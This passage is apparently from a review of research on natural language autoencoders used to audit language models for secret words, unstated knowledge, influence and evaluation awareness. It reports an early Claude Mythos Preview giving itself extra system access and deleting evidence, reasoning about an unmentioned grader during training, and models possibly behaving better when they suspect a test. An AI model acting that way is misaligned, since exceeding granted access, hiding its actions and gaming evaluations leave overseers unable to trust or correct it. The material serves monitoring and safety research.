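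Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, remove the shared text more directly. They give both versions of a model the same input and subtract one activation from the other at each position $p$:

$$\Delta_p = h_p^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_p^{\text{original}}$$

They then had the verbalizer describe $\Delta_p$, which revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. The models had 20 different secret words between them. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so an auditor could find the word without the model writing anything.

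A verbalizer trained on whole activations might not be able to describe a difference between two, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with analogies, such as adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man". At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, and they almost never named the subtracted one. The verbalizer might have completed some of these analogies itself, but that can't explain the secret words, which it had no way to know.

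Models trained to keep one word secret are an easy case, however, because the training may shift their activations in the same direction almost all the time. A passing thought in an ordinary model would probably produce a much weaker signal.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that an ordinary model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They worded each question 32 ways and gave Qwen either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

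Li and colleagues' older verbalizers failed to beat this baseline, so the result is good evidence that descriptions can be more useful than the text to the same model. But a better reader could find everything they contain in the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The experiment also can't show whether Qwen had worked out the author's native language while reading, or whether the verbalizer inferred it from awkward phrases recovered from the activations.

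### Whether a hint changed the answer

Descriptions have been less useful for finding out why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again to see whether the square had made a difference. A judge then tried to work this out from the NLA's description at that square. The judge's scores improved during the first 100 rounds of NLA training and then stayed flat, and none of their changes to the training method helped.

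Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar test to check whether the squares marked right answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing ask instead what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and suggest that activations may contain little information about such alternatives.

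In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood found signs that a model's activations contain information about whether pressure changed its answer, but that the NLA descriptions leave it out. Sood asked a Qwen and a Gemma model opinion questions with and without some form of pressure, such as a claim that most people choose option C, then used a simple classifier to predict three facts from the words of the descriptions. Each score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 200 survey questions, the classifier scored at least 0.98 for which answer the model gave and at least 0.81 for which answer the pressure favoured, where Sood could measure this. It scored only 0.58 to 0.60 for whether the pressure had changed the answer.

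A probe did better on the same activations. On one set of questions, it scored 0.765 using a single number from each activation, while the descriptions scored 0.577. However, the probe may have detected the model's uncertainty rather than a record of the pressure working, since uncertainty would also help predict whether pressure would change its answer.

Sood also tested whether NLA training rewards a verbalizer for reporting the influence. Adding a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had swayed the model didn't improve the reconstruction any more than adding a false one. This fits the earlier finding that a single false claim barely changes reconstruction scores.

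In another test, Sood planted an unusual word in every description where the pressure had worked and in none of the others, and a language-model judge missed the pattern. A judge's failure to find signs of influence in a set of descriptions is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

### Evaluation awareness

Developers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave better in a test than in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a scenario designed to tempt Claude Opus 4.6 into blackmail. Opus declined, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but one NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

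To measure this on a larger scale, the researchers describe 50 random tokens from the model's side of a conversation. They count the conversation as showing evaluation awareness if a language-model grader finds it in any of the descriptions. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Nobody can observe what the model really believes, so they changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure followed:

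- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of conversations counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, gives figures of 26% for a set of software problems called SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude.ai.
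- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between Opus's activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this vector while Opus worked raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six.
- **Realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. A chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

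The percentages need careful reading because one description in 50 is enough. If the descriptions were independent, a conversation would have a 26% chance of counting as aware when only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned a test:

$$1-(1-0.006)^{50}\approx 0.26$$

If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, about 5% of conversations would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, Opus wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA measure detected awareness, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant part of a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

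Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but argue that none of the three experiments shows that this state is a belief about being tested. It could instead represent how artificial a prompt seems, or whether the prompt is formatted like a benchmark. For example, rewriting the chemistry question makes it less artificial as well as less like a test.

Text inversion might also explain why some descriptions named a benchmark, such as SWE-bench, and so counted as aware. The verbalizer is a version of Claude and might identify the benchmark from text it recovered, even if Opus had not. Both the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts change the text, so neither can rule this out.

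Steering is better evidence because the prompts stay the same and the vector comes from an explicit statement about testing. But the NLA may simply detect the vector the researchers added, which wouldn't show that Opus represents the same idea without it. The drop after subtracting the vector is more informative because it suggests that the original descriptions depended on something in the vector's direction. That something could still be artificiality, if being told about a test also makes a prompt seem more artificial.

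Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by using obviously artificial prompts that aren't tests, such as puzzles people send for fun, and realistic prompts explicitly labeled as tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a step in this direction by including real conversations flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, which can resemble safety tests. The measure was low on these too, though not zero.

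They also considered asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the question might prompt it to put together clues it hadn't noticed, and a deceptive model could lie. Using an NLA avoids the prompting, and they think the NLA's report may be honest even when the model's wouldn't be.

### Audits and monitoring

Anthropic already uses NLAs to check models before release. According to Bazzani and Mossing, its researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor the model's output. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

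Anyone reading the record could see that Mythos had deleted evidence, so the NLA's main contribution was the motive, which is also the hardest part to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them in other ways, as they did in the language case by finding the faulty training data. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for ordinary behaviour, but that auditors lack independent checks where they most need them, for hidden goals and beliefs about being tested.

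Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive to describe every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mostly at the start of a reply. But it helped detect when Qwen had invented facts, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

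Because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to monitor a full-scale reinforcement learning run continuously by describing every token the model processes. They think simpler tools, such as probes, might need little enough compute to do this. They plan to use NLAs more narrowly, to check for unspoken evaluation awareness in future audits before release.
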